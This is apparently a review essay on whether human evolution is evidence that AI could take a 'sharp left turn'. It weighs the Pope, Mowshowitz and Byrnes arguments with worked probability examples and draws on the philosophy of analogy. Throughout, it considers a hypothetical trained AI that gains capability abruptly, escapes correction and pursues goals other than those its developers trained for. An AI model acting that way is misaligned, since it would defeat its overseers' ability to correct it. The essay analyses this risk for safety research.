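The argument's conclusion is also narrower than "at all" suggests. It concerns how fast AI will develop, so it doesn't address whether AI might come to dominate humans as humans dominate other apes. Pope makes a further argument about motives, that ancestral and modern humans are in effect separate training runs. Even as an illustration, the story of culture preserving learning that would otherwise be lost can't show how gradient descent would produce a sudden gain. Human evolution might still illustrate that a search process can produce a mind with aims other than the one the process selected for.

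### Repeating the human case

Pope lists what an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons that humans did:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimiser whose own training objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process has.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

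Here the "inner optimiser" is the brain's learning process, not the person it produces. That process learns by predicting sensory input and by responding to rewards such as food and relief from pain. Inclusive genetic fitness is not one of these signals, and during a person's life selection doesn't correct behaviour that leads to fewer descendants. Pope suggests that anyone worried about having built such a system by accident look for a part that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimiser does.

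He later explained the first condition with a machine-learning example. Suppose engineers want models that do well on some measure *C*, but train them on a different reward, *F*. After each round they check how the models did on *C*, adjust *F*, and start again with new models. They may end up with an *F* that rewards only things that usually accompany a high score on *C*. In a new environment, those things can occur without a high score on *C*, and models trained on *F* will then do badly on *C*.

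Descendants arrive too rarely and too late for a brain to learn from, so natural selection worked through separate appetites. AI developers have more freedom to choose what they reward. They could even copy a self-replicating model many times, count its descendants and reward it for having more, which selection could never do inside a single brain.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, replied that the conditions might hold for the AI industry as a whole. Many companies train models, some on objectives unrelated to human values. The market acts as a weak outer process, because companies copy the methods that do best on tests. Some companies will also supervise their training badly. Pope answered that no company was likely to get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than any earlier company. Byrnes objected that a company might not need that much, since a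 better learning algorithm could also produce a model with important new abilities. Pope agreed that this was a more likely cause of a jump, and said that his essay was mainly about the jump in humans.

The three conditions describe what it would take to repeat the human case, and an AI could become dangerous without meeting any of them. Mowshowitz had read the list as a claim about what misalignment requires, but Pope said he hadn't meant it that broadly.

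### Shared causes in different roles

Mowshowitz also objected that Pope's standard would rule out most reasoning from past cases, because no two events have exactly the same causes. Pope replied with a more careful version of the argument, which begins with likelihood ratios.

In Pope's reconstruction of Soares's view, humans were almost certain to jump if a general law makes learning systems do so, and almost certain not to if there is no such law. On those assumptions, the human jump is very strong evidence for the law. Pope instead thinks humans were almost certain to jump either way, because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost when people died. Both probabilities are then close to 1, so the jump is little evidence for or against the law.

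The surer we are of Pope's account, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1. Suppose someone gives the account an 80 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, a human jump was certain even without a general law; if it is wrong, they think the jump had only a 10 per cent chance without one. The chance of a human jump without the law is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the law would have made a jump certain, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.82, about 1.2. These numbers are invented, but they show that moderate doubt about Pope's account is enough to turn "no evidence" into weak evidence.

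Evolution and AI development have some causes in common, such as the laws of physics, and Pope does not claim otherwise. He thinks that a shared cause can have very different effects in two causal graphs, which are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects.

One such cause is that a stronger optimiser running for more steps makes more progress. In AI development, this means that models should keep improving as developers add computing power, much as they have been. In human evolution, the same cause combined with culture, which suddenly made a vast reserve of learning available, so we would expect an explosion of capability. Anyone who follows AI already believes that optimisation brings progress. Learning about the human explosion might make them more confident of this, but that would only lead them to expect the current trend to continue.

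To decide whether human evolution is evidence about AI, Pope would first ask whether the human outcome changes our estimate of any cause the two processes share, and then whether the new estimate changes our forecast for AI. He refuses to settle the matter by asking how similar the processes are. Most pairs of facts fail his test. For example, he says he can learn nothing about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme from the dust on his pillow.

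When he presents the argument in person, people often try to save the analogy by comparing natural selection to the programmers instead of to gradient descent. He thinks this fails for the same reason, because what leads a programmer to choose a training method has little in common with what led natural selection to produce the brain's.

This argument depends heavily on which causes the graphs include. If learning systems in general improve much faster once they can direct their own learning, that threshold would have a similar role in both graphs, and the human case would be evidence about where it lies or what happens beyond it. Pope's graph for AI has no such threshold, and we can't tell from the human record whether he was right to leave it out.

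Mowshowitz tested the claim with an imaginary history. He argued that we would surely be less worried about AI if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. Pope answered that such a world is close to impossible and would contradict nearly all his models of how optimising processes gain capabilities. His answer is consistent with the claim, since an outcome that was bound to happen is not evidence for anything. But it also means he finds the human record uninformative because he already has a confident theory of learning. Someone without such a theory could reasonably learn more from it.

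### What Pope still allows

Pope thinks fast takeoff is possible, and describes two ways it could happen. AIs could contribute to AI research, so that progress speeds up sharply around the time their contributions exceed those of humans. Or AIs could seek out training data that gives them new abilities. An AI might improve at bioengineering, for example, by running and analysing experiments much faster than human scientists do.

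He expects either of these to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly introduce an optimiser several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also thinks people could prepare, since they can already experiment with both processes in existing systems.

The gains might also be narrower. Pope attributes human versatility to many generations of work on expanding what people could learn from, not to a small change in the brain. In that case, an AI could suddenly become more general only if its training data broadened to match. The human case would give no reason to expect an AI to become good at everything at once.

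To judge whether alignment would keep up, he compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and expected no catastrophic conflict between any pair. He thought a new architecture might disrupt an alignment method's settings, but that ordinary engineering could fix this. He made an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a model's internal structure, which might have to change with the architecture. He urged researchers to measure such conflicts directly. His comparison covers modest advances made by humans, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if AIs made larger ones quickly.

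He is more worried about AIs that refine their own training data. A model gets its values much more from its data than from its architecture, so a model that trains on its own or its predecessors' outputs could drift in ways that are hard to foresee.

Pope also accepts that evidence about human brains can change a forecast about AI. He argues that some of the causes that determine what a brain learns play a similar role in AI systems. For example, brains don't learn by gradient descent, so other learning rules must be able to compete with it, at least in networks that resemble brains. People also learn from far less text than GPT-4 did, so there must be architectures that need much less data.

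This last lesson makes Pope's position less reassuring. If much more efficient ways of learning remain undiscovered, AI development may have a large untapped source of improvement, though a different one from the one humans tapped through culture. Whether capability then jumped would depend on whether developers found these methods gradually or all at once. On Pope's account, the human jump would still not be evidence for an AI one, but his argument that AI has no comparable source of improvement considers only wasted computing.

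### Source code in place of the genome

Byrnes had proposed a different comparison between human origins and AI two years before Pope's essay. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) compares the genome to the source code that engineers write, and within-lifetime learning to the training of a model. In this comparison, the engineers play the role of evolution. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes's 2025 review of the debate, repeats a later version in which evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings.

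| Human intelligence | AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | Source code for building and training the model |
| Within-lifetime learning | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |
| Evolution | At most, an automated search over a few settings |

Such a search might try different numbers of layers or step sizes and keep whichever worked best, but it would not produce the learning method itself. Natural selection, by contrast, produced the brain's whole learning system without anyone understanding it. On Byrnes's mapping, asking what training does to an AI's goals is more like asking how a child's experiences shape an adult than asking why apes failed to pursue fitness.

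Byrnes defines the analogy with evolution by three features. An outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself and can run without the outer one once the search is over. He thinks a future AGI may well have any two of these features, but doubts that it will have all three.

His main reason is that people are good at writing learning algorithms. These algorithms tend to rest on a few general principles that humans can understand, and they take so much computing to run that testing millions of random variants would be infeasible. A program that recognises trucks in photographs, by contrast, runs in a fraction of a second but has to capture countless details of shape and colour, so it makes sense to let a learning algorithm find it.

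A search modeled on evolution would also be very slow. If each candidate had to learn about the world from scratch before anyone could judge it, a single trial might take weeks or months. Byrnes thinks engineers would inspect the result and try to improve the design themselves rather than wait for an automated search to make its next small change.

Byrnes supports the match between training and lifetime learning by comparing how much information the brain and the genome can store. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion connections, far too many for the small human genome to specify one by one. He concludes that nearly everything an adult knows must come from learning. After a reader objected, he accepted that the number of connections doesn't directly measure how much information is stored, but he thought the conclusion would hold even on very conservative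 assumptions.

Byrnes identifies a weak point in his own argument. Training might produce a model that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can keep expanding it indefinitely, without further training and by methods its programmers don't understand. In 2021 he thought this was unlikely, but wrote that if it did happen, the comparison with evolution might be sound.

Byrnes did not find his own mapping especially comforting either. He expected very difficult problems in giving an AI the right goals whether engineers wrote its learning algorithm or a search discovered it, and he had no idea which would be safer. In the 2025 review, he agreed with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons, but he thought Pope explained only part of human progress. People pass ideas on, but they also judge which ones make sense and keep building on those. Byrnes agreed that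 language models shared the human advantage in transmission, since they had already absorbed much of what humans had written down. He did not think the models available in early 2025 could yet judge and accumulate ideas this way to any significant degree, and he expected a further transition when they could.

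## The case that it is weak evidence

Mowshowitz replied to Pope in October 2023. He thought some of Pope's distinctions between evolution and AI training were good, but he called Pope's central claim false, "or at least strongly overstated". He wrote that even a reader who accepted each argument in Pope's essay should not conclude that humans provide no evidence at all.

### A history without a jump

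We can test whether the human record is evidence by using Mowshowitz's imaginary history, in which progress was gradual and people tried to maximise their genetic fitness. If learning that this history had happened would make us less worried about AI, then learning what actually happened should make us more worried.

This follows from the rules of probability. Someone's confidence in a claim now must equal the average of the confidence they would have after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. So if one observation would lower their confidence, another would have to raise it.

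But the rule doesn't determine how far the belief should rise. Suppose someone gives an AI jump a 20 per cent chance and would drop to 5 per cent on learning that human progress had been gradual. If they thought a gradual history had a 30 per cent chance, learning the actual history should raise their estimate to about 26 per cent. If they thought it had a 0.1 per cent chance, their estimate should rise only to 20.015 per cent.

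So when Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible, he is in effect arguing that the rise is too small to matter. He also doesn't agree that he would be less worried in that world, since his forecast would depend on whatever new models of optimisation he formed.

Mowshowitz replied that he could easily invent the world in question. Its culture might always have honoured people with the most descendants, which could also explain why it developed so slowly. A commenter fairly objected that being able to write a story doesn't make it plausible. But the test also works with less extreme histories, and Mowshowitz suggested one in which humans took off later, more slowly and in a different way, perhaps through different luck. This history is harder to dismiss, because Pope's account of culture doesn't determine when the human jump had to happen or how long it had to take.

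The original test also combines a question about speed with one about motives, and Pope could be right about one and wrong about the other. On motives, he considers the hypothesis that trained agents do what their training rewards. He doesn't quite believe it, but it would be good news for AI developers if it were true. We would then also expect modern people to behave very differently from their ancestors, since each generation learns in different surroundings. So in his view, people's indifference to genetic fitness is no reason to reject the hypothesis.

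Mowshowitz's test shows that the human outcome is evidence for anyone who thinks it could easily have been different. He calls this evidence important, but the test doesn't show that it is strong. He also concedes that if the outcome was sufficiently certain in advance, there is no reason to cite it, and people should discuss whatever made it certain. He thinks people cite evolution because the causes were not obvious to most of them until they saw the result.

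### When an explained case still counts

Mowshowitz also objected that Pope's standard would rule out too many reference classes, the sets of past cases people use to estimate what will happen in a new one. He had not seen Pope or other sceptics propose such a standard elsewhere. He added that Pope often cites parallels between humans and AI as grounds for optimism, and that a critic could easily list as many differences in those cases.

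Human evolution is a single case, so any cause it shares with AI development is much harder to identify than one that recurs across many cases. Bridge budgets show the difference. If one bridge ran over budget because of a strike and another because of soft ground, neither problem need recur on the next bridge. A planner would still be foolish to ignore the overruns, because both also happened when planners left out problems they hadn't thought of. That pattern becomes visible across dozens of bridges.

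People do discard comparisons for the kind of reason Pope gives, when they know the mechanism well enough. A commenter defending Pope gave voting as an example. Natural selection usually favours traits that help individuals rather than groups, for reasons biologists understand. But an election between parties is designed to choose between groups, and nobody would predict that it will fail to do so just because natural selection usually does.

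The two also disagreed about Pope's imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., which fitted landmines as hubcaps. Mowshowitz said that if a major corporation had done this and still come to dominate the market, he would be less confident that other companies would notice obvious dangers. Pope replied that this assumes a cause common to EVO-Inc. and other carmakers, which his example rules out because space clowns run EVO-Inc. Mowshowitz's lesson is sensible for human companies because it depends on people having made a bad decision. Natural selection involves no decisions, so its results give us no similar reason to distrust AI developers.

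### What "no evidence" requires

The conclusion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* depends on two premises, that culture explains the human jump and that AI development lacks this cause. If culture doesn't explain the jump, a more general cause may have produced it, and that cause may also operate in AI. Even if culture does explain it, AI may also waste a great deal of learning, in which case humans show what can happen when a lineage stops wasting it. Only someone certain of both premises can conclude that human evolution provides no evidence. If a reader is 80 per cent sure of each, and the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 64 per cent.

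Some sympathetic readers had doubts about the argument. One commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* agreed that a small change to the brain's architecture probably did not make humans so versatile, but wished Pope had written "I think it was not", because nobody has observed this. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts the culture premise on biological grounds.

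An example with invented figures shows how much such doubts matter. Let G be the hypothesis that optimisers have a general tendency to jump in capability, and suppose someone gives it a 20 per cent chance before considering humans. Let *c* be the person's confidence that culture alone explains the human jump. Humans were certain to jump if G is true or culture is enough, and otherwise had a 10 per cent chance of jumping by some fluke. Without G, then, the probability of a human jump is

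*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1

and the belief in G after learning about humans is 0.2 divided by (0.2 + 0.8 × that probability).

| Confidence in culture (*c*) | Chance of a human jump without G | Likelihood ratio | Belief in G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 40% |

The top row shows Pope's position, in which the human example doesn't change the probability of G. A reader who finds Pope persuasive but isn't certain he is right would change their probability of G by three percentage points, and a reader who mostly disbelieves him would double theirs.

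Those three points come from the fluke explanation. With *c* at 0.8, the starting beliefs are 20 per cent for G, 64 per cent for culture without G, and 16 per cent for a fluke. After the person learns of the human jump, these become about 23, 75 and 2. But G is exactly as likely relative to culture as it was before, because both predicted the jump. Only evidence on which their predictions differ could distinguish between them, such as whether other learning systems jump when they have no wasted learning to recover.

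As another commenter on the essay pointed out, rejecting Pope's account altogether wouldn't automatically make humans strong evidence. With *c* at zero, the table's formula gives G a 71 per cent chance, but only if a jump had a 10 per cent chance of happening without culture or G. Some other cause peculiar to humans might have made it much more likely. If that chance were 50 per cent, the probability of G would rise only to 33 per cent.

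### Whether the tendency extends to AI

G alone is not enough to forecast a jump in AI, because a tendency might be common among systems that learn without supervision but disappear where engineers constantly measure progress and can change the method whenever they like.

Suppose that G, if true, has an even chance of extending to AI, that AI will certainly jump if it does, and that AI otherwise has a 10 per cent chance of jumping for unrelated reasons. The chance of an AI jump is then 0.1 + 0.45 × the belief in G, which comes to 19 per cent before considering humans. The human evidence raises this to 20.5 per cent for the reader with *c* at 0.8, and to about 28 per cent for the reader with *c* at 0.3. If both had been sure that G, if true, extends to AI, they would have started at 28 per cent and ended at 31 and 46 per cent. Doubt about whether G extends to AI therefore halves the effect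 of the human evidence, and a reader moderately convinced by Pope should raise their forecast by about one and a half percentage points.

Mowshowitz would presumably think an even chance is too low. He considers AIs that contribute to AI research very similar to people who work out how to train other people, and AIs that seek out training data very similar to people who prepare lessons for their children. Pope rates the first similarity as low and the second as moderate, and denies that similarity is the right measure. There is no agreed method for settling the probability, though philosophers have theories about when an analogy supports a conclusion and how far observers should discount an outcome they needed in order to exist.

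G is also only about speed. A sharp left turn requires alignment to fail too, and Pope complained that Mowshowitz had treated any sufficiently fast takeoff as a sharp left turn. Mowshowitz answered that he expects large enough gains in capability to break alignment under every known technique. He may be right, but the human jump makes that failure more probable only if what happened to human motives is also evidence, and that requires a separate calculation.

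### Counting humans twice

The 20 per cent in the example is someone's belief in G before considering humans, and hardly anybody has such a number. Everyone who thinks about learning systems already knows that humans outstripped the other apes, and many people first learned of the idea of a sudden jump in AI from that story.

Suppose a reader learns about human origins from Soares and then gives G a 40 per cent chance. Later they read Mowshowitz, decide that the human jump is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7, and multiply their odds by it. By counting the same fact twice, they raise their estimate to about 64 per cent without learning anything new about apes, humans or AI.

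To avoid this, the reader would have to estimate how likely G would seem to someone who knew engineering, mathematics and the results of AI experiments but had never heard of human prehistory. Nobody can do this exactly, but trying shows what other reasons there are to believe G. Pope suspects there are very few. He asks why, without the evolutionary analogy, anyone would even consider the specific claim that AIs will suddenly become more general just as all our alignment techniques fail. If there is no other reason to believe G, the starting figure should be far lower. A ratio of 2.7 would raise a starting figure of 2 per cent to only about 5 per cent.

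One commenter did offer Pope another reason to ask whether misalignment might begin when a system suddenly becomes more general. Whether a system does what we want depends on what it believes and which actions it can take, and that change affects both. This argument doesn't depend on human evolution, so someone who finds it convincing can form a belief from it and then count the human case once, as further evidence. They can do this even if human history first gave them the idea, as long as their confidence in it comes from elsewhere.

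Supporters of the culture explanation can make a similar mistake. Pope writes that once you know how much learning evolution was wasting, you can "easily predict" a human jump. But he and everyone else who holds this theory already knew about the jump when they formed it. The chance of a human jump without G, *c*, should be the one that someone using the theory would have given without knowing about the jump. People tend to overestimate how well they would have predicted something they already know, so *c* may be too high. If it is, the human case is somewhat stronger evidence than Pope thinks.

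Mowshowitz suspected that Pope had already absorbed the lesson of human evolution from other sources and so couldn't see why people kept citing it. Another mention of evolution adds nothing for someone in that position, though their forecast may still depend heavily on it.

### Evidence from AI itself

In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist expects evidence about AI and makes a face when the pessimist's "empirical evidence" turns out to be human evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* develops this complaint with an example about war. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next war. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that the war between Russia and Ukraine has caused fewer than a million, because almost any direct evidence about that war is worth more. The essay argues that broad comparisons with evolution may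 have deserved some weight in 2005, but researchers can now observe how trained AIs behave in situations unlike their training. It calls evolution's failure to give humans one particular abstract goal "extremely weak evidence" that AI developers will fail too.

Direct evidence about AI doesn't change the human case's likelihood ratio, but it can make the effect of that ratio on a probability very small. A ratio of 1.2 raises a probability of 20 per cent to about 23 per cent. If experiments on AI had already lowered the probability to 2 per cent, the same ratio would raise it only to about 2.4 per cent.

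Mowshowitz applies his own rule to direct evidence as well. He accepts that current alignment techniques working across a range of training methods is some good news, because they could have failed, which would have been bad news. But he finds this only slightly reassuring, since the models were all roughly similar in capability, and he expects the techniques to break when capability rises well beyond that. He doubts whether results from weaker AIs carry over to stronger ones. Human evolution is a poor substitute for those results because a finding about humans must also carry over from natural selection to AI training.

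## When a finding about one process can be carried over to another

Toxicologists can't ethically give people a suspected poison, so they give it to rats and try to work out what it would do to people. People who use human evolution to predict how AI development will turn out make the same kind of inference. They draw a conclusion about one case, the target, from another they already know something about, the source. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several tests for when this kind of inference is justified.

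### Which similarities matter

The British philosopher Mary Hesse set out an influential test in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), using terms that partly go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features that the source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy consists of their known differences. The neutral analogy is everything about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, which always includes the feature someone wants to predict. For example, the positive analogy between natural selection and gradient descent includes the fact that both make many small changes and keep what scores well. The negative analogy includes developers' ability to inspect a half-trained model and change what they reward, since neither is possible in natural selection. The neutral analogy includes whether a very capable AI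 would abandon the goal its training rewarded, as humans arguably did.

Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as Earth does. Nobody knew whether either feature had anything to do with life. A similarity can also weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. They are better evidence for life on the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, even though it was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder.

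Hesse therefore required the known similarities to be causally related to the predicted feature in the source, and required that there be no compelling reason to think the same kind of causal relation couldn't hold in the target. She also ruled out any analogy in which the target lacks something essential to how the source works. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, whose quantity stays the same as it flows. The analogy failed Hesse's test when they discovered that heat is not conserved.

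The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls both requirements sensible but too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn. If Pope is right about why humans jumped, then the argument that AI will jump for the same reason fails, because AI training wastes little learning. But that difference does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument about motives, which doesn't depend on wasted learning.

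Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes that a good analogy must state clearly how the shared features are connected to the predicted one in the source case, and that there must be no critical difference that would break this connection in the target case. In his example from geometry, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, so we might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area.

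The proof for rectangles shows why this is a good guess. Fixing the perimeter of a rectangle with sides *a* and *b* fixes *a* + *b*, and the product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The same rule holds for three positive numbers. A box with edges *a*, *b* and *c* has faces of area *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. Fixing the surface area fixes the sum of these areas, and their product is the square of the volume, so the volume is largest when the faces are equal, which makes the box a cube. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but none of the differences affects this proof.

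Nobody has a comparable proof for human evolution. Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture, while Yudkowsky puts more weight on better algorithms in the brain. If Pope is right, we should ask how much learning AI development wastes. If Yudkowsky is right, we should ask whether small improvements to a learning algorithm continue to bring large gains. We can't work out which question to ask by listing similarities between brains and neural networks.

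The philosopher John Norton doubts that there is any general test. He thinks each sound analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both cases. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that they were mountaintops, because the sun also lights mountaintops on Earth before the land around them. The covering fact was that light and shadow work the same way in both places. Norton's account is less useful when the covering fact is in dispute, as it is here. Many people cite human evolution because they want to know whether there is a general law by which training produces minds with unintended goals, so they can't assume that law to justify the comparison.

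Philosophers also disagree about whether a good analogy makes a hypothesis more probable or only shows that it deserves investigation. Hesse had no theory of how much support an analogy gives. Nappo (2022), in *Confirmation by analogy*, argues that analogies that meet Hesse's criteria can raise a hypothesis's probability by the ordinary rules of probability. Anyone who assigns a likelihood ratio to human evolution assumes something like Nappo's view.

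### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a problem for all such inferences, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. People rely on a source because they can't study the target well enough directly. But to justify the inference, they have to know that the target works the same way, and if they know that much about the target, they may not need the source.

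One response is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this makes inferences easiest to justify when we know least. Someone who had never heard of gradient descent would know of no differences between it and natural selection, so the assumption would let them apply every lesson of human evolution to AI.

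Steel's own solution, which he calls comparative process tracing, is to compare the two processes only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that would change the result. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on food crops. They cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but this might have another cause, and testing aflatoxins on people would be unethical.

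Researchers compared how the three species break down the poison. The first phase was similar in all of them, but in the second, mice were extremely effective at making the poison harmless, and rats and humans were not. In rats, a product of the poison also attached to DNA in liver cells, which then had an unusual number of mutations of one kind. The same mutations appeared in human cells grown in the laboratory. Rats were therefore a better guide to humans than mice, and researchers could establish this without following the whole process in a living person.

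Steel's method can only partly be applied to human evolution and AI. In Yudkowsky's account, human desires stopped promoting fitness when circumstances changed, and nothing corrected them. Researchers can look for the first part of this process in existing AI systems by training a model, putting it in an unfamiliar situation and seeing what it does. But the final stage, in which a capable learner pursues its own desires uncorrected, matters most for systems that people could no longer correct, and nobody can study those before they exist. This is a serious limitation because Steel's method is most useful when researchers can compare late stages. If every important earlier difference would show up at a late stage, researchers who find a match there don't need to check the earlier stages.

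Human evolution is also unusually hard to study. Toxicologists can give another group of rats a different dose, but nobody can raise a second line of hominins without culture to see whether their abilities still grow rapidly. AI developers can train many copies of a model and change one thing at a time. Current AI systems are therefore much easier to study, and they are probably also a closer guide to future AI. Human evolution is most informative about the final stage, because humans are the only known product of a blind search that came to understand the search and still didn't adopt its criterion, reproductive success, as their own goal.

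Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system it was meant to improve. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year, and at first almost everyone benefited. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. They also stopped giving the feasts and harvest bonuses that had secured their neighbours' labour. AI development could change similarly if AI systems do more of the research, and a comparison that fits current training might then no longer fit.

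### Reweighting a result for a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2014) sets out mathematically when a causal finding from one setting carries over to another, which it calls transportability. The method uses a causal diagram with a marker pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving a marker off is a substantive claim that the variable's mechanism is the same in both.

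Suppose researchers in Los Angeles run a trial and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results:

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

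Here *y* is the outcome, *z* is age, and do(*x*) means the researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The asterisk marks New York's probabilities, and Σ means adding over the age groups.

We can apply the same formula to trained minds, with invented numbers. Let the outcome be that a mind ends up with a goal other than the one it was trained for, and let *z* be how closely anyone supervised the training. Suppose this happens in 80 per cent of loosely supervised cases and 10 per cent of closely supervised ones. If 20 per cent of AI projects are loosely supervised, the predicted rate for AI is

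0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, or 24 per cent.

Someone who simply applied the rate from loosely supervised cases to all AI projects would predict 80 per cent.

Now suppose that every case in the source was loosely supervised. We would then know only the 80 per cent rate for loosely supervised projects. If we call the unknown rate for closely supervised projects *q*, the prediction is 0.16 + 0.8*q*, which could be anything from 16 to 96 per cent. Human evolution is a source of this kind, since selection doesn't correct an individual's motives during its life. More fossils would not narrow the range, because no hominin was supervised, but a different kind of source might. Pearl and Bareinboim mention later work showing that combining several sources can sometimes answer a question that no single one could. Animal breeders, for example, watch each generation and choose the parents, so we might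 learn something about *q* from the results of breeding.

Even the 80 per cent figure carries over only if loose supervision has the same effect on AI as it had on hominins. Someone who thinks that gradient descent forms goals in a different way would add a marker pointing directly at the outcome, and could then take no figure for AI from this source. Pope's argument that a shared cause can play different roles in evolution and AI development is in effect a reason to add such markers.

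Choosing the wrong variable can also spoil the prediction. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the trial recorded language skills instead of age, which is what affects how people respond. If New Yorkers acquire those skills earlier, they will tend to be younger than Los Angeles residents with the same score, so the result for that score won't carry over. "Loose supervision" could mislead in a similar way. Selection left motives uncorrected because it can't detect them, whereas a developer might leave a model uncorrected because it passed every test. We could call both cases loosely supervised, but they might differ in whatever makes goals go wrong.

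To use the method, one must already know roughly where the two cases might differ. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge this, and argue that a diagram at least makes the assumptions explicit. In the debate about human evolution, that knowledge is missing, and people disagree most about where the differences are.

### One case

Human evolution can't really supply the 80 per cent either, because a rate has to come from many cases. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), who study how gravitational-wave researchers deal with scarce data, note that people with different starting beliefs tend to converge if they see enough evidence. In frontier research they often don't see enough, so their conclusions still depend on those beliefs.

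Suppose two readers want to estimate how often loosely supervised training produces the wrong goals. The first is very unsure and starts as if she had seen two cases, one of which went wrong. The second is more optimistic and starts as if he had seen ten cases, one of which went wrong. Both then learn about humans and count them as one more case that went wrong.

| | First reader's estimate | Second reader's estimate |
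|---|---|---|
| Before any cases | 50% | 10% |
| After one case, which went wrong | 67% | 18% |
| After 100 cases, 80 of which went wrong | 79% | 74% |

A hundred cases would bring their estimates close together. After one case the estimates are still 49 percentage points apart, so most of the difference comes from what they believed before they considered humans.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

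Humans are also not a random sample of the lineages that might have become intelligent, because anyone who can ask how easily intelligence evolves must belong to a lineage in which it did. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, consider how this affects an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it before long.

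Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of them. In both, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Philosophers disagree about whether we can learn anything from the fact that it evolved on ours.

Two principles give different answers. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses that imply more observers.

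Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, you were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. Under self-indication, before learning your room number, you should have thought tails 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are now equally likely.

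Under self-sampling, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference group, the fact that we evolved is equally likely in both planetary scenarios, so it favours neither. Under self-indication, the same fact raises the odds of easy evolution by a factor of roughly 10<sup>1000</sup>, enough to outweigh almost any evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little biological evidence.

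The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved complex memory and the ability to use tools, as did crows and elephants on other branches. We were bound to find that these abilities evolved in our own ancestors, because we would not exist otherwise, but we were not bound to find them in octopuses or crows. Their repeated appearance is therefore evidence that they are not extremely hard to evolve, at least for animals that already have a simple nervous system. However, an octopus brain might work in a way that could never be developed into anything like human intelligence.

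The timing of evolution provides some evidence too. A "hard step" is a necessary change that would on average take longer than a planet remains habitable. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson in which many people each have an hour to pick five locks, and we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, even a lock that would take a million years on average opens in about 12 to 18 minutes, because otherwise the attempt would have failed. Hard locks therefore take about the same time in successful attempts, however hard they are. The time left after the last lock also tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next.

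Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, so hard steps in our history should be very widely spaced. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one occurred in the six million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. This makes it very unlikely that the evolution from ape to human took a long series of lucky steps, though it may have taken one such step.

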